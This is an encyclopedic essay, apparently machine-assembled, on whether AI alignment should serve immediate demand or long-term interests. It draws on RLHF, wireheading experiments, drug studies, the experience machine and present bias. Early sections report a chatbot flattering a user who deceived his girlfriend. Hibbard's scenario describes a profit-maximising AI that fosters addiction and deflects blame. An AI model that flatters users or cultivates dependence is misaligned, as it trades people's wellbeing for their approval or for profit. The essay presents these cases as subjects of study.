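# Immediate Consumer Demand and Long-Term Human Interests as Targets for AI Alignment

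## The argument and its premises

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue the aims they should pursue. People in the field disagree about which aims those are. A developer can build a system to serve immediate demand, meaning what people choose, pay for or rate highly at the moment of use, or to serve long-term interests, meaning what is good for people over time. The same product often does both. One argument, which goes back to essays from the mid-2000s, holds that once companies compete to sell AI, the two aims can diverge enough to put human survival at risk.

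An answer can satisfy a user's immediate demand without serving their long-term interests. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) includes an exchange in which a user asks a chatbot whether it was wrong to pretend to a girlfriend for two years to be unemployed. The chatbot's reply was that the user's conduct seemed to stem from "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship". Suppose the user likes this answer, clicks the thumbs-up button and says nothing to the girlfriend, who hears the truth from a friend a month later and leaves.

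That sequel is invented, but experiments support the first part of the story. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 800 people talk to a chatbot about a real quarrel from their past. Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Some people got a model that endorsed what they had done, and the others got one that disapproved. Those who were endorsed rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better and said they were more likely to use the model again. The researchers measured people's intentions right after the conversation, so how the quarrels turned out is unknown.

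### Targets, preferences and interests

Whether the chatbot did its job depends on its alignment target, which is whatever its makers intend it to serve. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, considers several candidates, mostly for the simple case of one person and one AI agent. Following instructions literally can produce results the person didn't want, as when King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold and his food did too. Following what the person meant works better, but people can intend foolish or harmful things. Gabriel therefore also considers targets based on the person rather than the request.

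A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what a person does. The user's thumbs-up reveals a preference for flattery. A reflective preference is one that a person endorses after thinking with the relevant facts in view; Gabriel's closest term is "informed preferences". The user might well have wanted a blunter answer if they had known that the girlfriend would find out. A person's interests are what is in fact good for them, which Gabriel says usually includes health, security, autonomy, social relationships and a sense of self-worth. Reflection brings people's preferences closer to their interests but doesn't guarantee that the two match. Gabriel, following David Hume, notes that a person with full information and no errors of reasoning can still want something self-destructive.

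Revealed preferences are attractive in practice because a machine can record behaviour as it happens, but behaviour is harder to interpret than to record. Gabriel notes that many different sets of aims fit the same observed actions. For example, a user who opens a chatbot every night may find it useful, be lonely or be unable to stop. Gabriel also lists reasons why people prefer things that harm them, including ignorance of the consequences, addiction and steep discounting of the future.

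This difficulty also arises in economics. In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) accept that a ten-year-old who picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla has shown a real preference, and that ice cream parlours should cater to it. They are more doubtful about a worker who puts all her retirement savings into her employer's shares, because workers surveyed rate such shares, on average, as less risky than a diversified fund. Choices can also depend on features of the situation that don't affect anyone's interests. Beshears and colleagues describe four companies that changed how employees joined their retirement plans. When employees had to sign up, between 25% and 43% belonged to the plan six months after being hired. When the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out, between 86% and 96% did. Inferring preferences from the enrolment figures would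 therefore lead to opposite conclusions about similar workers.

### How a preference becomes a training signal

Chatbots acquire their manner partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people are predicted to prefer. A language model first learns from a very large body of text. People then see two answers to the same request and mark the one they like better. From many such comparisons developers fit a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer *A* a score *r(A)*. A standard formula turns a difference in scores into the probability that a person prefers *A* to *B*:

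P(*A* over *B*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r(A)* − *r(B)*))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. The last step trains the language model to give answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the original model.

A preference signal is any rating, comparison, click or return visit that developers use to train or select a system. These signals come from both paid raters and ordinary users. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (OpenAI, 2025) describes using ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons for this purpose. In the case of the deceived girlfriend, the signal is recorded before she learns of the deception. What happens a month later can affect the score only if somebody follows up, or if the rater foresees it and marks the flattering answer down.

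### Whose long-term interests

The phrase "long-term interests" can mean at least three things. It can mean the interests of one person, such as how a user's own life goes later on. It can mean the interests of everyone now alive, including people who have never used a chatbot. Or it can mean the interests of future people, who do not exist yet and so cannot use or pay for one.

These interests can conflict. A couple who decide against children and spend their evenings on video games may enjoy their life and endorse it on reflection. If every couple did the same, there would be no future people. This could happen without anyone acting against their own interests, so evidence about whether a product harms its users or leaves them content would not settle whether it endangers the species.

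The choice of sense also changes how much the future counts. Beshears and colleagues estimate from household savings that people discount their own future at around 5% a year. The Stern report of 2006, a British review of the economics of climate change, used 0.1%, on the grounds that the welfare of future generations should count equally with that of people alive now and that only the possibility of human extinction justifies any discount. A loss a hundred years away counts for less than a hundredth of the same loss today at 5%, but about nine-tenths at 0.1%. An AI system that learned its discount rate from people's savings would give almost no weight to the twenty-second century, even though the savers were only deciding about their own retirement.

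Writers on this subject often switch from one sense to another without saying so. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "alignment myopia" for training on immediate preferences with too little attention to later consequences. The paper refers to "long-term individual and collective welfare" in a single phrase.

### The five premises

With the senses kept apart, the argument runs as follows.

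1. People often want immediate gratification. At the limit they want reward stimulation, which is the brain's reward signal produced directly, by electrode, drug or designed experience, without the thing it normally signals.
2. Satisfying that want can conflict with a person's own long-term interests.
3. Competition rewards AI products that satisfy it.
4. AI systems that developers train and select on immediate reactions take immediate gratification as their target.
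5. At sufficient scale this threatens human survival, and with it the interests of living humanity and of future people.

Each premise could be false even if the others are true. Perhaps most people who were offered intense, effortless pleasure would take a little and go back to their lives. Experiments with electrical stimulation of the brain bear directly on this possibility. Companies would then still compete and developers would still train on ratings, but the ratings would favour things people value for reasons other than pleasure. Gratification might also be mostly harmless, like choosing chocolate over vanilla. Buyers might avoid products they expect to regret, which would break the link between gratification and profit. A company in a fiercely competitive market could still choose its training signals carefully, for instance by asking users weeks later whether the advice had helped.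 Finally, a product can harm many people for a very long time without endangering the species, as distilled liquor has.

The argument depends on all five premises. A reader who thinks each premise is 80% likely, given the ones before it, would put the probability that all five are true at about 33%. Without premise 5, the argument supports a more modest conclusion, that commercial AI will tend to make its users worse off. That conclusion deserves attention whether or not anyone's survival is at stake.

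The argument also depends on how strongly "can" and "often" are read in its premises. The claim that gratification *can* conflict with a person's interests is almost undeniable, since a single case of overeating is enough to establish it. But the conflict threatens survival only if it is common and severe and persists after people notice it. The word "often" in premise 1 also has mild and strong readings. It is easy to document that people like sweets and flattery, but this falls far short of showing that they would give up food, company and children for the reward signal itself. People who find the argument obvious may have milder readings in mind than those who find it absurd.

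### Where the argument comes from

None of the early versions of the argument has all five premises in their present form. In one of them, *Runaway consumerism explains the Fermi Paradox*, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller (2006) tries to explain why we see no sign of alien civilisations. Miller argues that evolved minds follow cues that used to accompany survival and reproduction, such as the taste of rich food, rather than tracking survival and reproduction directly. Technology can produce these cues without the benefits they used to signal, and Miller thinks it improves at this faster than minds learn to resist. Most intelligent species would then die out slowly as they spent more time on pleasures and less on children. In this account the harm falls mainly on descendants who never come to exist, though much of Miller's scorn is for how people live now, with game consoles and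 television characters for friends.

Miller also gives a reason to doubt premise 5. Self-control varies and is partly heritable, so people who resist runaway consumerism will have more children than people who do not. He expects "practical-minded breeders" to inherit the earth. On this view, runaway consumerism is an unpleasant filter on humanity, but some people survive it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer best known for his warnings about advanced AI, gave the market mechanism its fullest early treatment in *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization* (2007). A superstimulus is an artificial stimulus that triggers an evolved response more strongly than anything natural did. His plainest example is a candy bar, which has more concentrated sugar, salt and fat than any food hunter-gatherers could find. It appeals to taste buds that evolved when those tastes were a fair guide to nourishment.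 Manufacturers have a strong incentive to make the bar tasty but no equally strong incentive to make it healthy, because people can't taste how healthy it is.

Yudkowsky then applies the same reasoning to video games, beginning with reports that at least three people had died after playing online for days without rest. He argues that competition pushes companies to make their games more addictive, even though players who lose their jobs cannot pay the subscription. A company whose game is 5% more addictive may take 50% of a rival's customers. He gives no data for either figure. They illustrate his claim that a slightly more tempting product can sell much better, and the argument depends heavily on whether this is true of real markets.

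One reader of the essay, posting as mtraven, predicted that games would evolve to be safer as well as more addictive, because killing the customer is bad business. Another replied that it is bad for the industry but not for the company, because if the leading game kills 10% of its players a year, a more entertaining rival that kills 15% still wins the whole market. A third had never bought World of Warcraft because they strongly suspected it would be addictive, and thought that overly addictive games would suffer if enough people reasoned that way. If customers foresee their own weakness, the third reader is right and competition offers some protection, but otherwise the game that kills 15% still sells.

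Yudkowsky also answers the objection that people can simply refuse. Refusing takes effort, so even those who succeed are worse off than if they had never been tempted. He describes willpower as an exhaustible supply of mental energy, a theory that psychologists have since disputed, but his argument requires only that resisting take some effort. He also doubts that regulators will help because, in his view, they build careers on failures spectacular enough for the newspapers, and a product that does low-grade harm to millions seldom provides one. The essay closes with a novel by Simon Funk in which artificial children, cuter and more fun to raise than real ones, bring the human species to an end. Yudkowsky himself labels this an argument from fictional evidence. It is most of the essay's support for the step from ruined players to human extinction, and the rest is his speculation that falling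 birth rates in rich countries have the same cause.

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, brings AI into the argument. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), he imagines a corporation named Omniscience that supplies everyone with an electronic companion. People talk to it, order food through it and let it direct their cars. All the companions connect to one central AI server, which uses their conversations to build a model of human society too complex for any person to follow. A self-driving car of 2015 had a simpler model of the world than its passenger did, so the passenger could tell it where to go. The chief executive of Omniscience cannot understand the server's model well enough to give it specific instructions, and so gives up and tells it to "Maximize profits".

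What follows requires no malice from the executive. Hibbard suggests that the server may encourage people to become addicted to it, create social pressure on those who abstain, and deflect the blame for any harm onto others. Users who have formed deep friendships with their companions may be reluctant to suspect them. He writes the corporation's aim as a sum over future years,

Σ γ^i · profit(*t* + *i*),

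where *t* is the present year, *i* counts the years ahead, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later profits count for less. A customer's well-being has no term of its own in this sum. It matters only if its loss lowers the profit of some later year, and a customer who is miserable but keeps paying lowers nothing. Adding "but don't harm anyone" to the instruction gives little help in Hibbard's telling, because somebody must then decide whether it is harm to sell people things that they do not really need.

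In Hibbard's Omniscience example, an executive states the goal of profit outright, and the server works out that addiction would help achieve it. With present chatbots trained by RLHF, nobody has to state such a goal or even hold it. If raters and users prefer flattery, training can produce a flattering model even at a company that sincerely wants to give good advice. The example therefore supports premise 3, on what competition rewards, better than it supports premise 4, that training on reactions turns gratification into a target.

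Hibbard does not think that gratification leads to extinction. The catastrophes he foresees have other causes, such as a technical flaw in an AI design or a ruling elite without compassion. He thinks it most likely that people of ordinary intelligence will be unable to compete with enhanced minds, and that the most intelligent will meet everyone else's physical needs out of compassion. Most people will spend their time on family, friends, games and art. He calls this future "bread and circuses", after the food and shows that kept the Roman public content, and says the bread and circuses will be really great. Viewers will enter films as characters, which he expects to be very addictive, and sex robots will be indistinguishable from people. He hopes humanity will instead use AI for scientific discovery and avoid what he calls a "hedonistic dead end". He also proposes a utility function with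 three arguments, which an AI would use to judge outcomes at one time from the standpoint of people at another.

In the same chapter, Hibbard makes a prediction that is not in Yudkowsky's essay. He expects greater intelligence to bring many new ways for people to become addicted, and also technology that helps them resist addiction. He does not say which will improve faster, or who would pay for the technology that helps people resist.

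## Do animals and people choose reward stimulation over survival?

In its strong form, premise 1 is that people want reward stimulation enough to give up food and company for it. Seeking the reward signal itself instead of what it stands for is called wireheading. The usual evidence for the premise is a story about rats, which Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) repeat in *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline*. In their version, James Olds and Peter Milner let rats stimulate their own brains by pressing a pedal, and the rats "eventually died from exhaustion". The story is wrong about Olds and Milner's 1954 experiment. Some rats in later experiments did neglect food for stimulation, but only under particular conditions.

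### What Olds and Milner found

James Olds discovered by accident that rats will seek out electrical stimulation of the brain. Norgren (2015), in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, recounts that Olds, a psychologist with little experience of brain surgery, aimed an electrode at a rat's midbrain and put it much too far forward. He set the rat on a table top and switched on the current whenever it wandered into a certain corner. The rat kept going back there, and when Olds moved the "rewarded" spot, the rat came to prefer the new one. He and Milner then tested more rats in a Skinner box, a cage in which an animal presses a bar for a reward, and found that the rats would press for the current alone.

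This showed that electrical stimulation of the brain could be a reward, but not what a rat would give up for it, because the rats were not choosing between stimulation and food. Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, tested how much pain rats would bear for stimulation, using a box with a lever at each end and an electrified floor between them. A rat could stimulate itself three times at one lever and then had to cross the floor to get three more at the other, while Olds gradually raised the shock. Well-fed rats bore far more pain for stimulation than rats that had gone 24 hours without food bore for a meal.

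Olds also let rats press for a day or two without a break. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus, which helps regulate hunger and thirst, pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, then woke up and continued at the same rate. The story of death from exhaustion may come from this experiment.

Other rats had enough much sooner, because the appetite for stimulation depended heavily on where the electrode was. A rat with its electrode in the septal area, nearer the front of the brain, pressed about 1,000 times an hour when it had one hour a day, but only about 1,000 times in total when it had a full 24 hours.

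### When stimulation competes with food

The starvation story comes from experiments by Routtenberg and Lindy (1965), reported in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*. They gave 14 rats one hour a day to press a lever for food, and no food outside that hour. They then added a second lever that delivered stimulation during the same hour. Rats with septal electrodes kept eating and maintained their weight. Some rats with hypothalamic electrodes spent the hour on stimulation, ate too little and lost weight, and would have died if this had continued.

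In the same year, a psychologist named Spies ran hungry rats through a T-maze with food in one arm and brain stimulation in the other. Rats with electrodes in the lateral hypothalamus kept choosing stimulation through long periods without food, while rats with electrodes elsewhere switched to food as they grew hungrier.

Spies suspected that the stimulation made the starving rats feel as though they had eaten. If so, we could learn little from their behaviour about how much they valued reward. Rossi and Stutz (1978), in *The self-deprivation phenomenon*, tested this idea with 16 rats. For half an hour a day over four days, each thirsty rat could press one lever for water and another for stimulation. The researchers later repeated the test with food. Eight rats almost completely neglected both the water and the food, while the other eight kept eating and drinking.

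Rossi and Stutz recorded on tape when each rat stimulated itself, then disconnected the stimulation lever and played the tape back, so that the rat received the same pattern of stimulation without having to press for it. All the rats, including the eight that had neglected food and water, now pressed for food and water about as much as they did with no stimulation. The stimulation itself had not removed their hunger or thirst, so the eight rats had kept pressing for it while hungry and thirsty.

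All eight rats that neglected food had electrodes in or near the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of fibres that runs through the hypothalamus and is central to reward. None of the other eight had an electrode in the bundle itself. The rats that neglected food had also pressed much faster for stimulation before any food was available, which suggests they found it more rewarding. Rossi and Stutz couldn't separate the effect of the electrode's location from that of the reward's strength, but either way, half the rats in this small sample preferred stimulation to food they badly needed.

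The schedule of these experiments matters as much as where the electrode is placed. A rat in Rossi and Stutz's experiment had access to both levers for half an hour and then to neither for 23 and a half hours, so any time it spent eating reduced its time for stimulation. Fekete (2026), in *Yes, we can! But should we?*, cites a 1981 study by Frank and colleagues in which rats had continuous access to both food and stimulation and did not deprive themselves of food. They could stimulate themselves for much of the day and still have time to eat.

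This result fits poorly with the strong form of premise 1. A person with an electrode and a battery would have access to both stimulation and food at all hours, which is much closer to the conditions in which rats ate than to those in which they starved. Continuous stimulation also doesn't seem to be fatal in itself. In *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation*, rats whose medial forebrain bundle was stimulated around the clock for up to six weeks lost weight at first, then regained it while the current was still on. Those rats had no control over the current, though, so the experiment doesn't show what they would have chosen.

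### Drugs, cages and company

Continuous access has the opposite effect with drugs. Johanson, Balster and Bonese (1976) let rhesus monkeys inject themselves with stimulants through a catheter whenever they liked. Peele and DeGrandpre (1998) report in *Cocaine and the Concept of Addiction* that two monkeys died from cocaine, and that all six with unlimited amphetamine or methamphetamine died. They also cite a 1978 study in which monkeys preferred cocaine to food. These studies are the best evidence that animals can choose reward stimulation over survival.

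Peele and DeGrandpre don't accept that conclusion. They point out that the monkeys in such studies lived in cubicles less than two metres across, wearing a harness that held the catheter in place, with a strong drug available for almost no effort and very little else to do. Small changes to the set-up made a large difference. In a 1986 study by Dworkin and colleagues, rats with unlimited cocaine all died within 28 days. Other rats, already used to cocaine, could get it only in alternate hours, twelve hours a day in total, and none had died when the study ended after 90 to 120 days.

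The second group of rats also took only about a quarter as much cocaine as the first. They could easily have pressed twice as fast in the hours when the drug was available if they had wanted as much of it as possible. Peele and DeGrandpre infer that cocaine building up in the body drives further use and disrupts eating, and that an hour's break lets it clear. If so, the deaths look more like poisoning than a considered trade of life for pleasure. They are then weaker evidence about what animals want, though the drug is no less dangerous to an animal that has started taking it.

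People who have had an unlimited supply of stimulants show a milder version of the same pattern. For *Unrestricted access to methamphetamine or cocaine in the past*, researchers interviewed 106 methamphetamine users and 96 cocaine users. Just over half of each group had once been able to take as much as they wanted, and the paper links such periods to heavier use long afterwards. The interviews couldn't include anyone who had died, and the link may not be causal, because people who already used more may have been better at finding a supply.

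The most famous attempt to show that surroundings affect drug use is Rat Park, a series of experiments that Bruce Alexander and colleagues ran in Canada in the late 1970s. They housed rats of both sexes together in a large enclosure with sawdust, boxes, tubes and a climbing pole, and kept other rats alone in small cages. All the rats could drink water or a morphine solution, and on most measures the isolated rats drank more morphine. The popular version, in which happy rats refuse drugs altogether, overstates this result.

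The Rat Park experiments had several weaknesses. Gage and Sumnall note in *Rat Park* that four deaths left only two isolated females in the first study, and those two drank the most. The researchers measured drinking by weighing bottles in the small cages but by counting drops electronically in the enclosure, so a leaky bottle could have produced part of the difference. When morphine was the only drink available, the rats in Rat Park drank more of it than the caged rats. In the second study, the gap between the groups was largest when the solution was very sweet and contained little morphine.

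Attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. When Petrie tried in 1996, the colony rats drank about as much morphine as Alexander's had, but the isolated rats drank much less than Alexander's isolated rats, possibly because the strain of rat had changed. An earlier study found that a richer environment did not affect morphine consumption and increased cocaine consumption. Khoo (2020), in *Have we reproduced Rat Park?*, concludes that nobody has directly replicated the original experiments, but other studies support the general idea because richer surroundings reliably reduce opioid consumption in rats.

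*Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models* (2018), by Marco Venniro and colleagues, is a better test of the choice itself. The researchers trained rats to press one lever for methamphetamine or heroin and another to open a door to a second rat for a short time. When both levers were available, the rats overwhelmingly chose company, even if they had taken large amounts of the drug and met the researchers' criteria for addiction-like behaviour. The researchers could reverse this preference by delaying the other rat's arrival or by shocking the rats' feet when they chose company.

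Something similar seems to hold for people. Lee Robins and colleagues followed American soldiers who had become addicted to heroin in Vietnam, where it was cheap and easy to find. Only about one in eight became addicted again within three years of coming home. Coming home changed many things at once, including the price of heroin, the danger the men faced and the people around them, so it is hard to say which mattered most.

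### A patient who asked for the device to be taken away

Few people have been able to stimulate their own brains at will. Portenoy and colleagues published the most detailed case in 1986, and Turchin and Denkenberger quote it at length. Surgeons had implanted electrodes in a woman to relieve severe chronic pain. One electrode, in a part of the thalamus that relays touch and pain, also turned out to produce erotic sensations. She could adjust the strength of the current with a dial.

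At her worst, the woman stimulated herself all day. She neglected her family and stopped washing, and she developed a chronic sore on the fingertip she used to turn the dial. She tampered with the device to get a stronger current, although high settings gave her attacks of rapid heartbeat and other symptoms. The stimulation brought her close to orgasm, but brief increases in its strength never produced one. Over two years of use, she developed frequent anxiety and a feeling of unreality, and she became almost completely inactive.

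She also begged her family at times to limit her access to the stimulator. Each time, after a short break, she demanded it back.

Her case fits premise 1 better than any of the rat experiments do, because food, family and everything else in her life remained available and she still neglected much of it. Revealed preference is also a poor guide here. The position of the dial alone would suggest that she wanted more current, but she also asked her family to take the device away, which looks more like a reflective preference. She was not content, but even contentment wouldn't have settled whether the stimulation was good for her. Fekete points out that an intervention in the brain can change the person who judges it, so someone who ends up content may be content because of the change.

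We can't tell from one case how common such behaviour would be. She was in constant pain, and doctors probably wouldn't have written up a patient who had the same sensations and mostly ignored them. Turchin and Denkenberger count only a few known human cases, all accidental. They also cite an article by J. Taylor about experiments in which depressed patients could stimulate themselves and did so only while depressed. If that is typical, many people would use reward stimulation as they use painkillers.

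### Wanting and liking

A rat that presses a lever 2,000 times an hour is not necessarily feeling much pleasure. Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, has spent much of his career showing that "wanting", the pull that draws an animal towards a reward, is distinct from "liking", the pleasure it gets when the reward arrives. The two usually occur together, but they depend on partly different systems in the brain.

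To measure liking without relying on how hard an animal worked for a reward, Berridge and his colleagues watched rats' faces. A rat licks its lips when it tastes sugar and gapes when it tastes something bitter, and human babies do much the same. The researchers then destroyed nearly all the dopamine in some rats' brains. Scientists had long thought this chemical messenger was the source of pleasure. The rats stopped eating and would have starved next to a full dish. But they licked their lips as much as ever when the researchers put sugar in their mouths, which showed that they still liked food even though they no longer wanted it.

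Animals can also want something more without liking it more. Berridge and Elliot Valenstein found in 1991 that stimulating the lateral hypothalamus could make rats eat eagerly without showing more pleasure at the taste. If anything, the rats showed more signs of disgust. In a more extreme experiment, Shelley Warlow, Berridge and colleagues (2020) stimulated part of the amygdala, a region involved in emotion and motivation, whenever a rat touched a metal rod that gave it an electric shock. Some rats returned to the rod repeatedly and even climbed over a barrier to reach it, though they are unlikely to have enjoyed the shocks.

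An animal's facial expressions are only indirect evidence of what it feels, but people can describe their feelings. Portenoy's patient reported pleasure, so she didn't only want the stimulation. But she kept using it for years while anxiety and inactivity took over her life, and the distinction between wanting and liking makes that easier to understand. According to a theory Berridge developed with Terry Robinson, repeated exposure to a drug can make the brain's wanting system more sensitive while the pleasure stays the same or fades.

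Strong demand for an AI product therefore need not show even that its users enjoy it. A count of return visits, or of lever presses, would look the same whether or not the behavior brought much pleasure. Hedonists, who hold that only pleasure is good in itself, might accept a shorter life in exchange for enough bliss. But if a product produces wanting without much liking, its users may give up other things and get very little in return, and a hedonist has as much reason to object to that as anyone else.

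### The experience machine

Reward stimulation produces a crude sensation, but Premise 1 also covers designed experiences, which could be much more appealing. Robert Nozick gave the best-known example in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Suppose scientists could give you any experience you wanted. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, and it would seem to you that you were writing a great novel or making a friend. You could choose the next two years of experiences from a large catalogue, then come out briefly to choose the following two. While inside, you would think it was all really happening. Nozick asks whether you would plug in.

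Nozick thought that we would not plug into the experience machine, and he took this as evidence of what we value. We want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. We also want to be a certain sort of person, and someone floating in a tank is hardly any sort of person. Finally, we want contact with a reality that people didn't make. Fekete gives a more everyday example. Someone who has struggled for months with a mathematical proof is offered the thrill of understanding it without the understanding. Many people would refuse, though some might accept.

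Most people who hear Nozick's version refuse. In Dan Weijers's *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2014), 84% of students said they would not plug in. But people may refuse for reasons unrelated to the value of reality. They may worry that the machine will break down, feel that they can't abandon their families, or just prefer the life they already have, a tendency psychologists call status quo bias.

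Felipe De Brigard tested for it in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (2010) by asking students whether they would leave an experience machine, instead of whether they would enter one. He asked them to imagine that a stranger comes to the door and tells them that someone plugged them into such a machine by mistake, and that it has produced their whole life so far. They can stay connected and forget the conversation, or disconnect. He gave different students different descriptions of the real life waiting for them outside.

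| What students heard about their real life | Would stay in the machine | Would disconnect |
|---|---|---|
| No details | 46% | 54% |
| They are a prisoner in a maximum-security prison | 87% | 13% |
| They are a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% | 50% |

If people valued contact with reality above all, nearly everyone should have disconnected, at least when they had a comfortable life to go to. But about half preferred to stay, even when offered a luxurious life in Monaco. De Brigard concludes that much of the resistance to Nozick's machine comes from reluctance to leave a familiar life. However, status quo bias can't be the whole explanation, because about half of those offered an unknown or luxurious life chose to leave everything they had ever known. The students who stayed may also have had reasons other than bias or pleasure, such as love for the friends and family, real or not,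 who were inside the machine.

Weijers tried to remove the bias instead of reversing it. His scenario is about a stranger named Suzie, who discovers that she has spent half her days in an experience machine without knowing it. Her days in the machine have nearly always been more enjoyable. Respondents say whether life in the machine or in reality would be better for her from now on, ignoring the effects on other people. Neither option is more familiar to Suzie, and the respondents' own lives are not at stake. The answers split 55% to 45%, which Weijers thinks is too close to count strongly for or against the view that only experiences matter.

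These surveys undermine the claim that nobody would choose designed experience over reality, but they don't show that people long for it. Respondents answered a hypothetical question, usually in a classroom, and had nothing to gain or lose. The machine in all these versions also offers a rich life, with projects and what seem to be friends. People willing to enter it may want those things and believe that a good imitation would be enough, which is very different from wanting to stimulate their own brains with an electrode.

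### How far the premise holds

Some people want reward stimulation, and many more want it for a short time. Drug use gives the best idea of the proportions because millions of people have tried drugs. Using a national survey of Americans, James Anthony, Lynn Warner and Ronald Kessler (1994) estimated that, of the people who had ever used each drug, about 32% had become dependent on tobacco, 23% on heroin, 17% on cocaine and 15% on alcohol. Most people who tried even heroin did not become dependent, and dependence is much less extreme than choosing a drug over survival.

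These figures might understate the appeal of a better product. Heroin is illegal, expensive, dangerous and stigmatized, so people have reasons to stop using it even if they still want it. Implanting an electrode currently requires major surgery, which Turchin and Denkenberger estimate costs $30,000 to $50,000. Nobody knows how many people would use a cheap, legal device that felt as good as heroin and had no obvious side effects. I would expect more than 23% of those who tried it to have trouble stopping, but I doubt that nearly everyone would, because some rats ate when food was always available and others chose company over methamphetamine.

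The strong form of premise 1 is therefore unproven for people in general, and the animal evidence that seems to support it comes mostly from settings where the animals had very few alternatives. A weaker form is well supported: reward stimulation can create a demand that some people cannot control and do not endorse, and that may bring them little pleasure. Such demand is enough for a company to make money.

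## When present choices conflict with a person's later interests

Premise 2 holds that satisfying a person's desire for immediate gratification can conflict with their long-term interests. The patient who begged her family to limit her access to a brain stimulator is an extreme case. More ordinarily, someone talks to a chatbot until two in the morning and is tired at work the next day. They may have given in to temptation or misjudged how tired they would be. They may also think the conversation was worth the tiredness, in which case it is much less clear that anything has gone wrong.

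### Exponential and quasi-hyperbolic discounting

To discount a benefit or a cost is to count it for less because it comes later. In the standard economic model, exponential discounting, each day of delay multiplies the value by the same number, δ (delta), which lies between 0 and 1. If today is worth *u*₀ to a person, tomorrow *u*₁ and so on, the whole sequence is worth

*u*₀ + δ*u*₁ + δ²*u*₂ + δ³*u*₃ + …

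Someone who discounts this way may care very little about the future, but they never change their mind just because time has passed. Delaying a pleasure and the harm it causes by a day multiplies the weight of both by δ, so whichever counted for more still does.

Real people often do change their minds. To allow for this, economists use quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which David Laibson brought into wide use in 1997. It adds a second number, β (beta), which shrinks everything that isn't happening now:

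*u*₀ + β(δ*u*₁ + δ²*u*₂ + δ³*u*₃ + …)

If β is 1, this reduces to the exponential model. If β is below 1, the person has present bias, which means they give extra weight to the present and so make choices that go against their earlier plans.

Suppose that β is 0.7 and δ is 1, and that a late-night chat gives a person 10 units of pleasure at the time but takes away 12 units through tiredness the next day. A day before the chat, the pleasure and the tiredness are both in the future, so the person values the chat at 0.7 × (10 − 12) = −1.4 and plans to refuse. On the night itself, the pleasure is immediate and only the tiredness is discounted, so they value the chat at 10 − 0.7 × 12 = +1.6 and accept, even though they have learned nothing new.

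With these numbers, the reversal happens only if the later harm is between 10 and about 14.3 units. If the harm is below 10, the person plans to chat and does. If it is above 14.3, they refuse even at midnight. Present bias of this size therefore leads people into choices that are somewhat bad for them, but not into much worse ones. The damage from one night is small, but it can add up if the same choice recurs every night.

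The person's response depends on whether they expect to give in. Someone who does would give up as much as 1.4 units of pleasure today to have the app blocked tomorrow night. Economists call this kind of self-imposed limit on later choices a commitment device. Someone who wrongly expects to resist sees no need for a block and will underestimate how much they will use the app.

### Four explanations for the same late night

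The app's log would look the same for four people who stay up for different reasons. The first consistently values the present more than the future. If β is 1 and δ is 0.7, the chat is worth +1.6 at midnight, as before, and about +1.1 when judged a day ahead, so this person plans to stay up and does. The second has a lapse of self-control, as in the example above. The third misjudges the consequences, expecting tiredness to subtract 8 units when it will subtract 12. The fourth has a habit that has changed their tastes, so that after a month of nightly chats, an evening without one feels empty.

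| Explanation | Would they choose the same a day ahead? | Would they pay for a limit? | Do they predict their own use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm taste for the present | Yes | No | Accurately |
| Lapse of self-control | No, they plan to refuse | Yes, if they foresee the lapse | Too low, if they don't foresee it |
| Mistake about consequences | Yes, until they learn the true cost | No | Accurately, though they misjudge the effects |
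| Habit | Yes, if they have allowed for the habit | Not because of the habit alone | Too low, if they overlook the habit |

These explanations can overlap. A person who partly foresees their lapses will want a limit but still underestimate their use. If the use is habit-forming, each lapse does more harm because it also adds to later temptation.

Regret is a limited test of whether a choice conflicted with a person's later interests. Someone who stayed up late may regret it when the alarm goes off, even if they consistently prefer a enjoyable evening to being rested the next day, because by then the pleasure is over and only the tiredness is left. People also dislike paying for holidays they would happily book again. Asking whether they would make the same choice next time is more informative than asking how they feel.

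How much people regret a choice also depends on how long ago they made it. According to *Remedying Hyperopia*, a paper about excessive self-control, much of the research on self-control assumes that indulgence leads to regret. Ran Kivetz and Anat Keinan found in 2006 that this was truer of the recent past than of the distant past. Over time, people's guilt about indulging faded and their sense of having missed out on fun grew.

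### Films and snacks chosen in advance

A more direct test is to compare what people choose for now with what they choose for later. Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman did this with films in *Mixing virtue and vice* (1999). They define a vice as something with a small reward now and a large drawback later, and a virtue as something with a small drawback now and a large reward later. By this standard, a light comedy is a mild vice and a demanding historical drama is a mild virtue. People tended to want the comedy tonight and the drama next week. BehavioralEconomics.com's entry on diversification bias summarises the related finding that people who choose several films at once usually include more highbrow ones.

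That finding can also be explained without a self-control problem. Read and Loewenstein (1995), in *Diversification Bias*, had already shown that people who choose several things together pick more variety than people who choose each one just before consuming it. Someone picking three films at once might therefore include a serious one just for variety. Behaviour outside the laboratory suggests that variety isn't the full explanation. Katherine Milkman, Todd Rogers and Max Bazerman found in 2009 that customers of an online DVD rental company kept highbrow films longer than lowbrow ones, perhaps because they kept putting off watching them.

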